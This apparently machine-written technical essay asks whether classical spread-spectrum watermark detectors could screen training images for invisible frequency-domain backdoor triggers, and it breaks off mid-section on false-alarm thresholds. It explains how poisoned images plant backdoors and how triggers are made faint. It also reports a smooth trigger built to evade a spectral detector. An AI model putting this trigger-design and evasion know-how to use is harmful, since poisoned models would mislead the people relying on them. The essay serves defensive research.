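# Spread-spectrum watermark detectors as a screen for invisible frequency-domain backdoor triggers in training images

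## Hidden patterns in training images and the question of screening for them

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly but assigns any photograph with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Through data poisoning, an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by slipping altered images into someone else's training data. The first triggers were visible patches. Later designs alter the image's frequency spectrum, which spreads the change over the whole picture and makes it too faint to see.

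Engineers have used faint spectral patterns to watermark images since the 1990s. In spread-spectrum watermarking, the owner of an image spreads a secret pattern, called the carrier, thinly over many of the image's frequencies so that they can recognise the image later. Designers of watermark detectors can calculate how often the detectors will raise a false alarm. If a frequency-domain trigger is in effect an unwanted watermark, the same detectors might find poisoned images before anyone trains a model on them.

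### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor using handwritten digits. They stamped a small pixel pattern in the corner of an image of a 7, for example, and labelled the image as a 1. A network trained on a mixture of clean and stamped digits learns the shapes of the numerals from the clean ones, and learns from the stamped ones that the pattern means "1". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) reports that with a tenth of the training set poisoned, the pattern activated the backdoor more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean digits dropped by only 0.17%, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary digits would not notice the backdoor.

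The tenth in this example is the poisoning rate, the share of the whole training set that the attacker has altered. The 99% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Testers measure it only on images from other classes, because classifying a triggered 1 as a 1 doesn't show that the trigger worked.

Much lower poisoning rates can be enough. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images from a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A patch trigger succeeded every time, and a pattern blended into the whole picture succeeded 94.8% of the time. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned image in ten thousand.

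The digit attack is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the image's label to the target class. Anyone who checks the labels can see that a 7 labeled as a 1 is wrong. Clean-label poisoning keeps the correct labels. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added the same faint signal to some of the images in the target class. For digits, the signal was a gradual increase in brightness from left to right.

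Leaving the labels correct means that the attacker has to poison more images, because a network can already recognise a 4 by its shape and has little reason to rely on a ramp as well. When Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of one digit's images, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the digit. At 40%, it ranged from 69% to 91%. Since the ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers, 40% of one class is about 4% of the whole training set. The labels of these images contain no evidence of poisoning, so a screener has to look for it in the pixels.

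### Images as sums of waves

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites an image as a sum of waves that run across it at different spacings and angles. For a grey image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, where $f(p,q)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $p$ and column $q$, the standard formula is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{p=0}^{H-1}\sum_{q=0}^{W-1} f(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{up}{H}+\frac{vq}{W}\right)}$$

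Each coefficient $F(u,v)$ describes one wave in the image, which completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right. Low frequencies, with few cycles, describe broad shading, and high frequencies describe edges, fine texture and noise. The coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests. Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients come in mirrored pairs of equal magnitude, and changing one requires a matching change to the other. An inverse formula, with the sign of the exponent reversed and a factor of $1/HW$ in front, turns the coefficients back into pixels.

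The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does a similar job with cosines alone. Its "type II" form, which JPEG compression uses, is

$$D(k,l)=w_H(k)\,w_W(l)\sum_{p=0}^{H-1}\sum_{q=0}^{W-1} f(p,q)\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{H}\left(p+\tfrac12\right)k\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{W}\left(q+\tfrac12\right)l\right]$$

with weights $w_N(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w_N(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for $k>0$. Here $k$ and $l$ count half-cycles. The coefficients are ordinary real numbers, with a sign in place of a phase. These weights also preserve energy: the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixels. (Some authors use other weights. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, print weights half as large on each axis, which divides every coefficient by four and changes nothing else.)

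Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies, because brightness and colour mostly change gradually between pixels and abrupt edges take up little of the picture. Zeng and colleagues cite the finding that average spectra fall roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2, and their own average over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images has the same general shape. An exponent of 2 is the usual value for power (the square of the magnitude), and it means that doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. A faint added wave therefore overlaps with much more image energy at low frequencies than at high ones.

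Every wave in these sums crosses the whole picture, so changing one coefficient affects every part of it. In a 32×32 grey image, adding 32 to a single DCT coefficient with $k$ and $l$ both above zero changes no pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, because the two weights multiply to 2/32. Applying the DCT to the altered image recovers the full 32 in that one coefficient.

A trigger can also be simple in the spectrum even if its designer worked only with pixels. For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues used a horizontal sine wave with six cycles across a 32-pixel image, which is a single mirrored pair of coefficients in the DFT. Both transforms are linear, so the spectrum of a poisoned image is the spectrum of the original plus the spectrum of whatever the attacker added, apart from small errors from rounding pixel values or clipping them to the allowed range.

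### Measuring how faint a change is

Papers on invisible triggers usually report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the altered image with the original:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE, the mean squared error, is the squared change averaged over all pixels. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. In the calculation above, the total squared change is $32^2=1024$ over 1,024 pixels, so the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 48.1 dB.

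A value that high suggests invisibility, because an average change of about one grey level is hard to see, but it doesn't prove it. Raising one pixel by 32, instead of one coefficient, gives the same total squared change of 1,024 and the same PSNR of 48.1 dB, but it produces an isolated dot that may well be visible on a smooth background. Tajalli and colleagues found that measures of distortion disagree in this way on real attacks. Small patches score well on measures that add up the total change but badly on a measure of the largest single change. The researchers warn against inferring stealth from any one measure.

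Low peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNRs) are also misleading. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used three existing watermarking programs to make triggers for an image-editing model. Two of the programs had average PSNRs of only 31.9 and 28.4 dB, but Chen and colleagues still judged the marked images perceptually similar to the originals. The backdoors made with these programs worked 95.6% and 89.4% of the time, respectively. The third program had the highest PSNR, 37.9 dB, but its backdoor was the weakest, working 55.2% of the time.

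People screening data can't calculate PSNR because it requires the original image, which only the attacker has. PSNR is also meant to indicate what a person would notice, whereas a classifier adds up evidence over the whole picture and over many pictures. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain against Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut the strength of a DFT trigger on handwritten digits to a tenth, and the attack success rate fell only from 99.99% to 98.48%, though training took 48 passes through the data instead of 3. If a network can pick up such a weak signal, a detector might be able to as well.

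### Why a trigger resembles a watermark

A digital watermark is a pattern embedded in an image, sound recording or video, usually to prove ownership or trace illegal copies. It should be imperceptible and survive ordinary processing such as compression. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) illustrates the simplest kind, in which a random pattern is added to the pixels and the image is later correlated with the same pattern to check whether it is there. The marked image is $x+w$, where $x$ is the original image, or host, and $w$ is the added pattern, or carrier. The poisoned image of Barni and colleagues has the same form, $x+v$, where $v$ is the trigger.

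Attackers noticed the resemblance between watermarks and triggers some time ago. Liu and colleagues say that a DFT watermark motivated their trigger, because a change in the spectrum spreads through the image rather than staying in one region. *BlindNet backdoor* also makes its trigger from a watermark. Research on both backdoors and watermarking continues. *FreqDoor* (2026) applies a frequency-domain trigger to vision-language models, which answer prompts about images. *SpreadMark* (2026) puts spread-spectrum embedding inside a neural network and recovers the message mainly by matched filtering, a refined form of correlation.

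Defenders have borrowed less from watermarking. To connect research on machine learning security with research on watermarking, Quiring and colleagues treated watermark detection as a two-class problem of separating marked from unmarked inputs. They matched two attacks on machine learning, fooling a trained classifier and copying it through repeated queries, with attacks on watermarks. They left out poisoning because they considered the other two to be the ones with concrete counterparts in watermarking.

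As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run a classical watermark correlator over a poisoned training set, so the case for doing so rests on theory and indirect evidence. Two existing methods come close, but neither correlates an image with a known pattern and compares the result with a calculated threshold. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) examines a neural network's internal representations. It has a section on the "Detection and Removal of Watermarks", but "watermarks" there means triggers, and "spectral" refers to the singular values of a matrix, not to image frequencies. Zeng and colleagues look for triggers in the DCT, using a neural network that they train to tell clean spectra from altered ones.

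### What the screener has to work with

Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers who run the training themselves from attackers who can only tamper with the data. Screening a training set makes sense against the second kind. The screener is whoever is about to train the model, perhaps on images from the web or an outside supplier. They have all the images and labels but no trained model yet. They do not know whether an attack has taken place, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets.

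They may also have a small set of images that they trust. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a clean holdout set a standard assumption in the field. That assumption may be hard to satisfy for someone whose only source of images is the one under suspicion.

Few backdoor defences act before training. Of those that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training and another 33% during it, with pre-training and hybrid methods at less than 5%. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defences that act early can remove suspicious images, try to clean them, or change the training procedure so that those images do less harm. A watermark detector would be used to remove them. Two rates describe its performance: the detection rate, or the share of poisoned images it flags, and the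 false-alarm rate, or the share of clean images it flags.

### The analogy as an argument

The claim that watermark detectors will work as a screen, with error rates that engineers can calculate beforehand, depends on four premises:

1. The spectra of clean images are predictable enough to set a threshold.
2. The trigger adds the same signal to every poisoned image.
3. The screener knows that signal or can recover it.
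4. The trigger's designer did not shape it to escape such a detector.

If one of them fails, screening may still be possible by other means, but the calculated error rates no longer apply as they stand.

The $1/f^{\alpha}$ falloff only partly supports the first premise, because it describes an average over thousands of images, whereas a false alarm comes from a single image that happens to resemble the pattern. The threshold should depend on how widely individual clean images scatter around the average, and above all on how often extreme cases occur.

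The second premise holds for the ramp and the sine wave of Barni and colleagues because both are fixed triggers, which Abad and colleagues contrast with triggers that vary from one image to the next. A trigger from a watermarking program is not necessarily fixed. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on classifiers in which a neural watermarking model produced a different invisible trigger for each image.

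The two situations differ most on the third premise. The owner of a watermark chose the carrier and keeps a copy, which a correlation detector needs and the screener doesn't have. The screener may still be able to recover the pattern, since a pattern that repeats across many images leaves a trace in all of them. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates a candidate pattern for every pair of source and target classes and then tests whether one target class stands out.

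The fourth premise is that a watermark designer wants the detector to succeed, while a trigger designer wants a classifier to respond to the trigger and a screener to miss it. The trigger designer can also adjust the design once a screening method becomes known. Zeng and colleagues designed a trigger this way against their own detector, which had used high-frequency traces to catch earlier triggers 98.5% of the time on average. They built a smooth trigger without such traces, and the new backdoor still worked 97.25% of the time.

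## How correlation detectors find a watermark in the DCT and DFT

The watermark owner's detector is the right place to start because it sets an upper limit on how well a screener can do. The screener does not have the carrier and cannot do better than someone who has it and uses it well.

### Many small changes that only the owner can add up

*Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon, 1997) describes one of the best-known spread-spectrum schemes for images. Three of the four also patented it, and the steps here follow their patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (2001). To mark an image, the owner computes its DCT and picks the largest coefficients, leaving out the one that records average brightness. The owner then draws a random number for each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These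 numbers, perhaps 1,000 of them, are the carrier $w$.

The owner can combine the carrier with the coefficients $x$ by any of three rules, in which $a$ sets the strength of the mark:

$$x_i'=x_i+a\,w_i,\qquad x_i'=x_i(1+a\,w_i),\qquad x_i'=x_i\,e^{a\,w_i}$$

The first rule is additive. The other two are multiplicative, so they change large coefficients more than small ones. This design assumes that viewers are less likely to notice a given change in a large coefficient. If $a$ is 0.01 and the carrier values lie between −1 and 1, the second rule changes each coefficient by at most 1%.

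The inventors put the mark in the coefficients that matter most to the picture because compression and blurring mostly discard high frequencies. Anyone could strip a mark from the high frequencies with little harm to the image, but removing one from the largest coefficients would visibly damage the image. The patent adds that "significant" can also refer to "machine perceptual significance, for instance, machine feature recognition". The inventors had copyright in mind, but an attacker might also want to put a trigger in coefficients that matter to a machine.

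"Spread spectrum" comes from radio, where it means sending a narrow signal over a much wider band, so that little of its energy falls on any one frequency. A receiver who knows the code can gather the energy up again. A watermark is spread over an image's coefficients in the same way. If the carrier is +1, −1, −1 and +1 and the strength is 2, the owner adds 2, −2, −2 and 2 to four coefficients. These changes sum to zero, but if the owner first multiplies each one by its carrier value, they all become positive and sum to 8. This total grows with the number of coefficients, while the image's own contributions have random signs after the multiplication and largely cancel.

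### Detection with the original image in hand

Cox and colleagues assumed that the owner had kept the unmarked image. The owner subtracts its coefficients from those of the suspect copy and reverses the embedding rule, which leaves an extracted carrier $w^*$, usually damaged by whatever has happened to the copy. The similarity score compares the two:

$$\text{sim}(w,w^*)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^*\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}$$

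If the copy does not contain the carrier, $w^*$ is independent of $w$. The numerator is then a sum of independent normal numbers, each multiplied by a fixed $w_i^*$, with variance $\sum_i (w_i^*)^2$. Dividing by the square root of that variance gives a score with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever $w^*$ is. A score above 5 occurs by chance about once in 3.5 million tries. If a carrier of 1,000 numbers survives undamaged, $w^*$ equals $w$ and the score is about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32.

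This calculation does not use any statistics about photographs, because all the randomness is in the carrier. For a backdoor trigger, however, the false-alarm rate depends on what clean images look like. The brightness ramp that Barni, Kallas and Tondi used on handwritten digits, for example, is not drawn at random, and a photograph lit from one side may contain a similar ramp.

The inventors tested robustness by damaging a marked image in various ways and checking whether the right carrier still scored above random ones. It did after they shrank the image to half its width and height and enlarged it again, which discarded three quarters of the data. It also did after JPEG compression at 5% quality, although distortion was already visible at 10%. In another test, they printed the image, photocopied it and scanned it back in. The score was again well above chance after they subtracted the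 average from the extracted carrier and kept only the signs of its values. When they marked one image five times with different carriers, all five stood out among 1,000 random ones. The same happened when they averaged five separately marked copies.

Training images are routinely resized and compressed, so it is encouraging that a faint spectral pattern can survive these steps. But the inventors had the original image throughout. In a cropping test, they used it to fill in the missing three quarters of the picture before looking for the mark. They also reported scores rather than the error rates over a large collection of images that a screener would need.

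### When the image itself is the noise

*Watermark Embedding and Detection* (Zhong, 2006) distinguishes the detection that Cox and colleagues used, which requires the original, from blind detection, which does not. In blind detection, the host stays in the data and interferes with the mark. A screener also lacks the original and so faces the same interference.

The simplest blind detector is linear correlation. Suppose that $N$ coefficients carry the mark, that their values $x_i$ in clean images are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the carrier consists of equal numbers of +1s and −1s. The suspect image has coefficients $y_i$, and the detector computes

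$$T=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,y_i$$

In a clean image, $y_i=x_i$. Each product $w_ix_i$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, so their average $T$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/N$. In a marked image, $y_i=x_i+a\,w_i$, and

$$T=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,x_i+\frac aN\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,x_i+a$$

because every $w_i^2$ is 1. The mark therefore moves the output by exactly $a$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The shift divided by the standard deviation is the detectability index:

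$$d=\frac{a\sqrt N}{\sigma}$$

The table shows this for a carrier whose standard deviation is a tenth of the host's ($a=1$, $\sigma=10$). In the last column, the detector's output follows a normal distribution and 1% of clean images exceed the threshold.

| Marked coefficients | Standard deviation of $T$ | Detectability index | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 | 9% |
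| 400 | 0.50 | 2 | 37% |
| 900 | 0.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 5 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 10 | nearly 100% |

Quadrupling the number of coefficients doubles the index. One channel of a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 coefficients, so under these assumptions a carrier this faint could not get much beyond the third row. A large photograph has far more coefficients. Zhong tested detectors of additive marks on a million sets of 1,000 artificial coefficients at this ratio of mark to host, and the measured error rates agreed with the calculated ones.

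A mark is much easier to detect when the original is available. Suppose that compression and other processing add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each of 100 marked coefficients. In blind detection, this noise combines with the host's standard deviation of 10, and the index is $10/\sqrt{104}$, or 0.98, so the mark is nearly undetectable. Subtracting the original leaves only the processing noise, which raises the index to $10/2=5$ and makes the same mark very hard to miss.

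Squaring the index gives $a^2N/\sigma^2$. The numerator, $a^2N$, is the total energy of the mark, so the index does not depend on how many coefficients that energy is spread over, provided that they vary equally in clean images. A trigger made of a single sine wave can therefore have the same index as a carrier spread over a thousand coefficients. The patent similarly says that, for the same robustness to noise, quadrupling the number of coefficients allows the change in each one to be halved, which leaves the total energy the same.

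Spreading the watermark over many coefficients makes the detector's error rates easier to calculate, because a sum of many independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution even if the individual terms do not. Zhong warns that this approximation can fail if there are too few coefficients. With a sine wave, the detector's output depends on one or two coefficients, so its false-alarm rate depends on how often those coefficients take extreme values in clean images.

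### The matched filter

Plain correlation weights every coefficient equally. In natural images, low-frequency coefficients vary much more than high-frequency ones, so the noisiest coefficients dominate the sum. The matched filter corrects for this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has the variance of each coefficient on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.

Its form follows from comparing two explanations of the data. If clean coefficients have a joint normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$, the logarithm of the probability of $y$ with the mark, minus the logarithm of its probability without the mark, is

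$$-\tfrac12(y-aw)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-aw)+\tfrac12\,y^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y
=a\,w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y-\tfrac12a^2\,w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w$$

The last term does not depend on the image. Only $w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y$ does, and this is the matched filter. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate, as long as the normal model is right. (If clean coefficients have a mean other than zero, the screener subtracts it first.)

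The mark shifts the filter's output by $a\,w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w$, and the variance of the output is $w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w$. Dividing the square of the shift by the variance gives the squared detectability index:

$$d^2=a^2\,w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w$$

When the coefficients are uncorrelated, the squared index is the sum of their separate contributions, $a^2w_i^2/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of coefficient $i$. For example, suppose a carrier of strength 1 occupies 50 coefficients with a standard deviation of 20 and 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Plain correlation, which ignores this difference in standard deviation, has an index of 0.69. The matched filter has a squared index of $50/400+50/25=2.125$, so its index is 1.46, more than twice as high. The 50 coefficients with the smaller standard deviation contribute 2 of the 2.125. If the power of clean images falls as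 $1/f^2$, moving a trigger to twice the frequency without changing its strength doubles the index, because the standard deviation there is half as large.

A matched filter has the same index on raw pixels as on DCT coefficients if both use the correct covariance, so detection does not require the frequency domain. Applying an invertible linear transform $A$ to the image changes the carrier to $Aw$ and the covariance to $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and $A$ cancels in the formula for $d^2$.

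The DCT makes the covariance easier to estimate. For a 32×32 grey image, the full covariance matrix has 524,800 different entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand clean images. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but different DCT coefficients are much less so, so a screener can often treat the matrix as diagonal and estimate only 1,024 variances. This weakens the filter if the ignored correlations are substantial.

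### Coefficients with heavy tails

The normal model is not a good description of individual images. Most DCT coefficients in a photograph are small and a few are very large, whereas a normal distribution with the same variance has more moderate values and far fewer extremes. Hernández, Amado and Pérez-González (2000), in *DCT-domain watermarking techniques for still images*, replaced it with a generalised Gaussian distribution:

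$$f(x)=A\,e^{-|\beta x|^{c}},\qquad \beta=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(3/c)}{\Gamma(1/c)}},\qquad A=\frac{\beta c}{2\,\Gamma(1/c)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and $c$ sets the shape. The formula gives the normal distribution when $c=2$ and the Laplacian, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, when $c=1$. Lower values make the tails heavier still. *Novel Techniques for Watermark Extraction in the DCT Domain*, an earlier conference paper by Hernández, Amado and Pérez-González on the same approach, reports that $c=1/2$ fits low-frequency coefficients reasonably well. High-frequency coefficients are closer to normal, or sometimes Laplacian.

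They split the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, as JPEG does, and gave each of the 64 coefficient positions in a block its own shape and standard deviation. Comparing the probability of the image with and without the mark then leads to a likelihood-ratio detector:

$$l(y)=\sum_i\beta_i^{c_i}\left(|y_i|^{c_i}-|y_i-a_iw_i|^{c_i}\right)$$

When $c=2$, the bracket becomes $y_i^2-(y_i-a_iw_i)^2 = 2a_iw_iy_i-a_i^2w_i^2$, and only the first term depends on the image. If all the coefficients have the same variance and the mark has the same strength everywhere, the sum is a linear correlation. If the variances differ, it is the matched filter for uncorrelated coefficients. For any other value of $c$, neither is the best detector.

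The detectors differ in how much a single large coefficient can affect the result. Suppose a coefficient is 200, its carrier value is +1 and the strength is 1. In plain correlation it adds 200 to the sum, as much as the mark contributes over 200 coefficients. Under the Laplacian model the bracket is $|200|-|199|=1$, the same as for a coefficient of 20 or 2,000. With $c=1/2$ the bracket is $\sqrt{200}-\sqrt{199}$, about 0.04, whereas a coefficient of 4 gives $\sqrt4-\sqrt3$, about 0.27. Small coefficients therefore contribute most, because a change of 1 in them is hardest to attribute to the picture itself.

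To measure the gain, Hernández and colleagues marked the 256×256 test photograph "Lena" with 1,000 keys, each of which generates a different carrier. They measured performance as a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean of the detector's output divided by its variance. The ratio was 21.4 dB for the correlation detector, 29.1 dB for the Laplacian one and 29.4 dB for the one with $c=1/2$. Their formulas had predicted all three to within about 0.6 dB. Almost all of the gain came from replacing the normal model with a heavy-tailed one, and the choice between the two heavy-tailed models made little difference.

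In this detector, the mark moves the mean output from $-m$ to $+m$, so the detectability index is twice the square root of the ratio, or about 23 for correlation and 59 for the best detector. A mark with an index of 23 is already unmistakable. But a 32×32 image has one sixty-fourth as many coefficients, so if nothing else changed, both indexes would fall by a factor of eight, to 2.9 and 7.4. At 1% false alarms, correlation would then miss about a quarter of marked images, and the best detector would miss almost none. This scaling is rough because small images have different statistics, but it suggests that the choice of detector matters more for CIFAR-sized training images than for the photographs on which watermarking engineers tested their methods.

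These figures don't carry over directly to screening, because Hernández and colleagues tested 1,000 carriers on the same picture, while a poisoned training set has the same trigger in many pictures. Zhong objects to varying the carrier because the theory behind the detectors treats the carrier as fixed and the host as random. The choice can change which detector performs better. For multiplicative marks in coefficients with $c=0.5$, Zhong calculated two detectors' performance relative to the strength of the mark. With a fixed carrier, the detector matched to $c=0.5$ scored 0.707 and one that used absolute values scored 0.655. With a random carrier, the matched detector scored only 0.408 and the other scored 0.548.

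Zhong's version is the one that applies to a fixed trigger. If the coefficients are exactly Laplacian and the trigger is faint, the likelihood-ratio detector multiplies the index of plain correlation by about $\sqrt2$, a gain of 3 dB. The gain is larger when the tails are heavier, but it is not guaranteed to reach 8 dB.

Plain correlation also has two practical advantages. Zhong points out that it does not require the strength of the mark, which the likelihood-ratio detector has to subtract from every coefficient. A screener who knows a trigger's pattern may well not know its strength. The correlation detector's index also depends on the host's standard deviation but not on the shape of the host's distribution, so a wrong value of $c$ does not affect it.

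Processing can also change the shape. In tests of reading a hidden message after JPEG compression, Hernández and colleagues calculated that the Laplacian detector would do slightly better than the one with $c=1/2$, though it does worse without compression. Zhong found that after noise is added, the best setting also differs from the host's original value of $c$, and that estimating $c$ from the noisy data roughly approximates the new best value. So a screener should fit the model to images that have gone through the same compression and resizing as the training set.

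### Multiplicative marks in Fourier magnitudes

The magnitudes of the DFT coefficients offer a different place for a mark, because moving the image changes only the phases. If someone shifts the picture by $p_0$ rows and $q_0$ columns, with the pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other, the new coefficients are

$$F'(u,v)=F(u,v)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{u\,p_0}{H}+\frac{v\,q_0}{W}\right)}$$

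The exponential has a magnitude of 1, so $|F'(u,v)|=|F(u,v)|$. A carrier in the magnitudes stays where it was, so the detector doesn't have to search for the alignment. In practice, a shift usually cuts off one edge of the picture and brings in new material at the other, so the magnitudes change a little.

Magnitudes cannot be negative, and the additive rule could push a small one below zero. Designers therefore tend to use the multiplicative rule, $y_i=x_i(1+a\,w_i)$, applying the same factor to both members of each mirrored pair. For the same reason, a normal or Laplacian distribution centred on zero is the wrong model. Barni, Bartolini and De Rosa, in *A New Decoder for the Optimum Recovery of Non-Additive Watermarks*, developed a detector for marks of this kind that minimises missed detections at a chosen false-alarm rate. (Barni later worked on the ramp and sine-wave triggers as well.)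 As Ng, in *Statistical Models for Digital Watermarking*, explains, it uses the Weibull distribution:

$$f(x)=\frac{\delta}{\theta}\left(\frac{x}{\theta}\right)^{\delta-1}e^{-(x/\theta)^{\delta}},\qquad x\ge0$$

The scale $\theta$ sets the typical magnitude at a given frequency, and $\delta$ sets the shape of the distribution. If the real and imaginary parts of a coefficient are independent and normal with equal variance, its magnitude follows this distribution with $\delta=2$.

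The detector again compares probabilities with and without the mark. When the mark is faint, and all the coefficients have the same $\delta$, the part of the comparison that depends on the image is proportional to

$$T=\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{y_i}{\theta_i}\right)^{\delta}$$

This is still a correlation, but with rescaled magnitudes raised to a power. In clean images, each term $(x_i/\theta_i)^{\delta}$ has mean 1 and variance 1. If the carrier has equal numbers of +1s and −1s, the means cancel and the variance of $T$ is $N$. The mark multiplies each term by $(1+a\,w_i)^{\delta}$, which is roughly $1+\delta a\,w_i$, so it shifts $T$ by about $\delta aN$. The detectability index is therefore about $\delta a\sqrt N$. Changing 400 magnitudes by 5% each, with $\delta=2$, gives an index of 2.

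The index does not depend on the scale $\theta$, because the mark's strength is proportional to the host magnitude. A multiplicative mark is therefore as detectable at low frequencies as at high ones, unlike an additive mark of constant strength. The detector must still divide by $\theta$, or a few very large low-frequency magnitudes will dominate the correlation. The power to which it raises the rescaled magnitudes matters much less. With $\delta=2$, correlating the carrier with the rescaled magnitudes instead of their squares would lower the index only from $2a\sqrt N$ to $1.91a\sqrt N$.

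In robustness tests, Barni, Bartolini and De Rosa found that their detector outperformed classical correlation. In *Optimum decoding and detection*, Barni, Bartolini and colleagues (2003) extended the approach to marks that carry several bits. Ng replaced the Weibull distribution with the generalised gamma, which includes the Weibull as a special case, and reported better detection.

Zhong compared additive and multiplicative marks in DCT coefficients, keeping the mean squared change to the image the same and using the best detector for each. Multiplicative marks were easier to detect when $c$ was above about 1.3, and additive marks were easier to detect when it was below. Zhong considered values of 0.5 and 1 typical of many natural images, which favours additive marks. Heavier tails mean more small coefficients, where an additive change stands out but a multiplicative change is tiny.

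### The carrier, the embedding rule and the host model

All of these detectors start from a known carrier. If the screener has only an approximation, and the clean coefficients have equal variance, the index falls in proportion to the correlation between the approximate carrier and the true one. A correlation of 0.5 halves the index, which has the same effect as losing three quarters of the marked coefficients. The approximation must also match the carrier's position. For the six-cycle sine wave of Barni, Kallas and Tondi, a horizontal error of one pixel leaves only 38% of the index. A screener without a carrier must first estimate one from many images.

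The embedding rule matters just as much. Plain correlation can miss a multiplicative mark in DCT coefficients because the coefficients can be positive or negative. The mark adds $a\,x_iw_i$ to each coefficient, and multiplying by the carrier turns this into $a\,x_iw_i^2$, which equals $a\,x_i$ because $w_i^2=1$. Since $x_i$ is positive as often as negative, the average shift is zero, and a screener with the exact carrier could still find nothing. Correlating the carrier with the absolute values of the coefficients would reveal the mark, because $|x_i|$ is never negative. In backdoor terminology, a multiplicative trigger is sample-specific because the signal it adds depends on the image, even though the carrier never changes.

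The third requirement is a model of the host that gives at least a standard deviation for each coefficient and preferably the shape of its distribution. Assuming the wrong shape reduces detection power somewhat. A standard deviation that is too low also makes the real false-alarm rate higher than the calculated one. This requirement is the easiest for a screener to meet, because it concerns ordinary images and not the attacker's choices. According to Ng, a detector can estimate the host's parameters from the marked image. A screener could do the same with a suspect training set if the trigger is faint or the poisoned images are few.

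## False alarms, from one image to a whole training set

Setting a detector's threshold requires more than knowing each coefficient's standard deviation. A useful threshold lies far above the detector's typical output, at values that few clean images produce, and a model that fits typical images well can still be badly wrong about these rare ones.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

Tian, Bloom and Baum (2010), in *Method and Apparatus for Setting a Detection Threshold*, a patent application, picture the choice of threshold as two overlapping bell curves, one for the detector's output on unmarked works and one for its output on marked works. Lowering the threshold catches more marked works but also raises more false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson rule is to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and then choose the detector with the highest detection rate at that level. If the output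 on clean images is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the threshold is

$$T=\mu_0+z\,\sigma_0$$

where $z$ is 2.33 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Tian and colleagues report that makers of video recorders typically allowed a copy-control watermark only one false alarm in $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ detections, because a false alarm could stop someone from recording a wedding. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) used a rate of one in a million to compare older and newer watermarks. They argue that holding this modest rate under every kind of attack matters far more than reaching $10^{-100}$ under a few.

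The rule suits a screener because the false-alarm rate depends only on the detector and on clean images, so the screener can set the threshold without knowing the trigger's strength. The detection rate does depend on that strength, and it falls as the threshold rises. A trigger with a detectability index of 5 is caught 99.6% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 60% of the time at a rate of one in a million.

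### Normalised correlation and the angle formula

Plain correlation has an awkward property: a high-contrast photograph has large coefficients, so it tends to give large outputs with any pattern. Normalised correlation corrects for this by dividing by the lengths of both vectors:

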